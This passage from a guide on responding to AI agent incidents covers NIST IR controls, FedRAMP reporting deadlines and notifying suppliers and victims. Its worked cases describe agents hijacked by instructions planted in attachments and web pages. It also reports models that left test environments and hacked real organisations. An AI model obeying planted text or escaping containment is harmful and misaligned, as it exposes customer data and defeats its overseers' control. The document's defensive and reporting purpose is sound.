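Each record shows how one response went, and comparing records can reveal a campaign or a recurring weakness. IR-5(1) requires automated mechanisms to track incidents and to collect and analyse information about them. IR-4(4) requires the organisation to correlate incidents and its responses to them to gain an organisation-wide view. Storing records in a database without comparing them satisfies neither requirement.

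Suppose the support team records a strange ticket, an employee reports that the email assistant hid a message, and a developer finds that a coding agent fetched an unfamiliar web page. Each incident is minor, and a different team handles each one. A weekly search for shared details shows that all three involve the same outside domain. The security team can then block the domain everywhere and search every agent's logs for it.

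The search should cover several fields. A hash of the planted text will match only exact copies, so an attacker can evade it by changing one word. Outside addresses, requested actions, tool servers and credential identifiers stay useful for longer because they are harder for the attacker to replace.

Comparing responses across incidents is also useful. If the account API key was the last credential to stop working in four of the past five incidents, the organisation has a problem with that key, whatever caused the incidents. It might replace the key with short-lived tokens or give the analyst on duty permission to disable it.

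CISA does something similar with reports from many organisations. In November 2026, it changed its incident reporting form, partly to help analysts spot attacks that might be linked (Pogorelec, 2026, *CISA tweaks cyber incident form to spot attacks that might be linked*). The new form collects more detail based on MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*). Shared terms let analysts compare incidents described by different people. An organisation can get the same benefit internally by choosing one list of attack names and requiring every team to use it.

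### Why near-misses count

A hijack can be a near-miss in the ordinary sense if the agent acts on the planted text but another control prevents the harm, although the term "SI control near-miss" does not cover hijacks. The simplest solution is to record such a hijack like any other incident and enter "no harm" as the outcome.

NIST, NSA and CISA note that near-misses may reveal weaknesses in controls. The following invented figures for the support agent over two quarters show how.

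| | First quarter | Second quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Planted instructions the agent read | 200 | 200 |
| Instructions it obeyed | 12 | 30 |
| Harmful actions the gateway blocked | 11 | 30 |
| Harmful actions completed | 1 | 0 |

The agent obeyed 15% of the instructions in the second quarter, up from 6%, perhaps because of a model update. A manager who sees only the bottom row would miss this and conclude that security had improved. The gateway prevented all the harm by stopping 30 out of 30 actions, but a gateway that misses up to about 10% of such actions could still produce that result. The team should find out what changed before a harmful action gets through.

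The top row counts only the instructions that a detector or a person noticed, so a better detector will raise the count. One email to 500 employees could also count as one attempt or as 500, so the team should count campaigns and sessions separately. If every agent ignored a campaign's instructions, a single line for that campaign is enough.

### Reporting under IR-6

Clause a of IR-6 requires personnel to report suspected incidents to the organisation's own responders within a period the organisation chooses. Clause b requires the organisation to report incident information to authorities it names. For agents, a sensible period under clause a is 15 minutes after someone notices odd behaviour, because a hijacked session may still be running.

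Clause b needs more preparation, since several outsiders may have a claim to the information and they need different things. The support agent's owner might use this list:

| Recipient | What they need | When |
|---|---|---|
| Operator of each outside tool | Credential identifiers and the period of misuse | During containment |
| FedRAMP and affected agencies | The contents FedRAMP prescribes | By FedRAMP's deadline |
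| Customers whose data leaked | What the agent disclosed, when and to whom | As privacy law and contracts require |
| Model supplier | Model version, request identifiers and the planted text | The same day |
| CISA | The attacker's methods and addresses | Within a few days, if no law sets a deadline |

IR-8 requires the response plan to define reportable incidents and address information sharing, so staff shouldn't have to work these out during an incident. For breaches involving personal information, IR-8(1) also requires the plan to include a process for deciding whom to notify and another for assessing the harm, embarrassment, inconvenience or unfairness to the people affected. No FedRAMP class includes IR-8(1), but the 27 exposed accounts are a reason for a company with a support agent to adopt it.

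The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), which Congress passed in 2022, will create a broader duty to report to CISA. Operators of critical infrastructure will have to report substantial incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. CISA expected to finish the rule by September, according to SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026). On 10 November, Mascellino reported that the rule was still waiting for White House review. Companies that the rule will cover should prepare for the 72-hour limit now, because the record described above contains most of what they are likely to need.

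### FedRAMP's deadlines

Cloud providers that serve federal agencies have much shorter deadlines. FedRAMP's older rules, *Incident Communications Procedures* (2025), required a provider to report any incident within one hour of identifying it, regardless of severity. FedRAMP's *Incident Evaluation and Communication* replaces that deadline with ones that depend on the provider's class and the expected effect on agencies.

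The provider must first decide whether the incident is reportable. It is if it affects the confidentiality or integrity of federal customer data, or is likely to. The provider should then estimate the Potential Agency Impact N-rating (PAIN):

- N1: a minimal effect on one or more agencies
- N2: a narrow effect on one or more agencies
- N3: a disruptive effect on one agency
- N4: a debilitating effect on one agency, or a disruptive effect on several
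- N5: a debilitating effect on several agencies

A provider that doesn't promptly estimate the rating must treat the incident as N5. FedRAMP made the estimate optional so that providers could run one automated process with one set of deadlines.

| Class | First report, N3–N5 | First report, N2 | First report, N1 | Updates, N3–N5 | Final report, N3–N5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 6 hours | 1 business day | 1 business day | Every business day | 3 business days |
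| C | 1 hour | 24 hours | 1 business day | Every 6 hours | 6 hours |
| D | 15 minutes | 1 hour | 1 hour | Every 3 hours | 3 hours |

The deadline for the final report runs from the end of recovery. Class A has the same deadlines as Class B, but the final report is the only one that is mandatory for Class A. Within each class, N3, N4 and N5 have the same deadlines, so an estimate gives the provider more time only if the estimate is N1 or N2.

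Suppose the support agent's owner has a Class C certification. At 09:50, the team confirms that three of the exposed accounts belong to an agency, which makes the incident reportable. If the team skips the estimate, the first report is due at 10:50. If it finishes an estimate of N2 at 10:05, the report is due at 10:05 the next day. Under the old rule, the deadline would have been 10:24, one hour after the analyst declared the incident.

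The new deadline can be later because it is counted from when the provider finishes its evaluation. FedRAMP requires the evaluation to be prompt but sets no fixed time limit, so a slow provider could delay its report without missing the deadline. But the first report must include the times of detection and of the completed evaluation, if available. An agency can compare the two and ask about a long gap.

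A Class D provider might have to report before it has contained the incident. If the team had completed its evaluation at 09:24, the first report would have been due at 09:39, when the access token and the API key still worked. FedRAMP asks only for the information available at the time, so the team can send an incomplete report. The report should state which credentials are still active, because an agency might be able to block them on its side.

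The first report also covers the affected agencies, the types of data involved and the recovery plan. Updates add the observed activity, signs others can search for, the root cause and any related entry in the public vulnerability list. A hijack through a planted attachment will often have no such entry. The provider emails FedRAMP, notifies each agency by that agency's own procedure, and posts the report in its online trust centre. Filling in all this by hand within the 15-minute limit is impractical, and FedRAMP recommends automation. The software should take facts from the incident record and the logs, never from the agent's own summary.

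Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026) notes that "likely" replaces the older "potential" and appears to narrow what providers must report. This matters for agents because a session could reach data it may not have opened. An exposed API key for 4,000 accounts creates potential access to all of them, but the logs may show that actual access was unlikely. An agency may still have to assess potential access to personal information as a breach, even if FedRAMP's rules don't require its provider to report it. The agency can close this gap with a contract that requires the provider to notify it whenever a hijacked session could have reached the agency's data.

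Containment can also trigger different reporting rules. If the company switches off the support agent and agencies lose access to a service, the provider reports the outage through a status page that covers at least the past 30 days, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. Providers must also submit quarterly reports that list their reported incidents, or attest that there were none, along with lessons learned and planned changes. The follow-up work under clause c of IR-4 can supply most of that text.

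The new rules have applied to new certifications under 20x, FedRAMP's newer certification route, since 4 July 2026. They become mandatory on 1 January 2027 for existing certifications and for new ones under Rev5, the older route. Holders of existing Rev5 certifications then have a grace period until 1 June. Until a provider adopts the new rules, its customers should check which deadline it is using. If a provider doesn't know the rules or lacks proper procedures, FedRAMP will request a corrective plan and allow three months to carry it out, after which the provider may lose its certification.

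### Telling the suppliers

Two enhancements cover suppliers. IR-4(10) requires an organisation to coordinate its handling of supply chain events with the other organisations involved. The theft of Drift's tokens was such an event, because the attacker entered through a supplier. IR-6(3) is broader and requires the organisation to give incident information to the provider of any product or component related to the incident. In the support agent's case, the model supplier did nothing wrong, but the model followed instructions in the attachment, so the organisation should inform the supplier. FedRAMP includes IR-6(3) in Classes C and D.

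The operator of an outside tool needs to know first, because it may be able to stop the misuse. In the worked case, the ticket service blocked the access token nine minutes after the refresh token was revoked. A contact number and wording agreed in advance could have shortened that delay. The operator should also check its own logs for other uses of the credentials between 09:04 and the time each one stopped working.

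Reporting the incident to the model supplier can wait until the session is contained. The supplier needs the model version, the times and identifiers of the requests, the planted text and the results of any replays, so that it can look for the same attack against other customers and add it to its tests. It doesn't need the 27 customer accounts, and sending them would spread the breach further.

Because an agent may read the supplier's support mail, the safest way to send the planted text is in an encrypted file, with a plain description in the message and the password sent separately.

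These duties are still vague for AI. After its May workshop, NIST listed the division of responsibilities among model developers, deployers and users as future work. For now, the contract with the model supplier should set a response time, name a contact and limit what the supplier may do with the report.

### Key practices 8 to 10

The October guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA ends with a Report stage, which has three practices: coordinate with affected parties (8), notify government (9) and share information publicly (10). The agencies wrote it after OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies disclosed over the summer that their models had left test environments and hacked real organisations. Johnson says many of the companies' researchers think hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes may have occurred. If so, some affected organisations may still not know what attacked them.

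These practices are a useful checklist for the support agent's owner, although the guidance is not mainly about hijacks. Under Practice 8, the company would contact the 27 customers and anyone else whose systems the agent touched. If a hijacked agent had emailed a harmful link to another firm, that firm would need the sending account, the time, the message identifier and, if the message contained instructions for AI agents, a warning about them.

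Reports to FedRAMP and the affected agency already partly fulfill practice 9. A report to CISA is worth adding even where no law requires it, because CISA can compare it with reports from elsewhere.

Under Practice 10, the company has to decide whether to publish the exact text of the attachment. Other teams could then search their own tickets for it, but attackers could copy it. A reasonable compromise is to publish the method, the outside addresses and the lessons, and to share the full text only with suppliers and trusted security teams. Under IR-4(8), which no FedRAMP class includes, an organisation can name in advance the outside groups it will share and correlate such information with.

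### What the guidance offers victims

*NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* (Parnes, 2026), an opinion piece published on 3 December, criticises the guidance for leaving victims dangerously exposed. The criticism is persuasive because the guidance is for organisations that train, test or deploy agents, not for a company that finds someone else's agent in its network.

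The guidance does mention such companies. Its definition of a control incident includes actions that affect outsiders, and a footnote notes that an agent could compromise a third party's system. Besides practice 8, it recommends a channel through which outsiders can report incidents (practice 2). Both practices help the victim only if the operator knows about the incident, follows voluntary advice and can be found.

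A victim can handle much of the response to an intrusion by someone else's agent as an ordinary cybersecurity incident, applying IR-4 as it would for a human intruder. Finding out whose agent it was is harder. After Hugging Face disclosed its July intrusion, OpenAI took four days to connect its own agents to it.

A victim is more likely to find the agent's operator if it saves server names, account names and any text the agent left behind, and sends them to CISA and to the AI companies it suspects. Once it finds the operator, it should ask for a full list of the agent's actions against its systems, any credentials the agent obtained, copies of any data it took, and confirmation that every related session has stopped. The operator can provide this quickly only if it has kept the kind of record that IR-5 requires.
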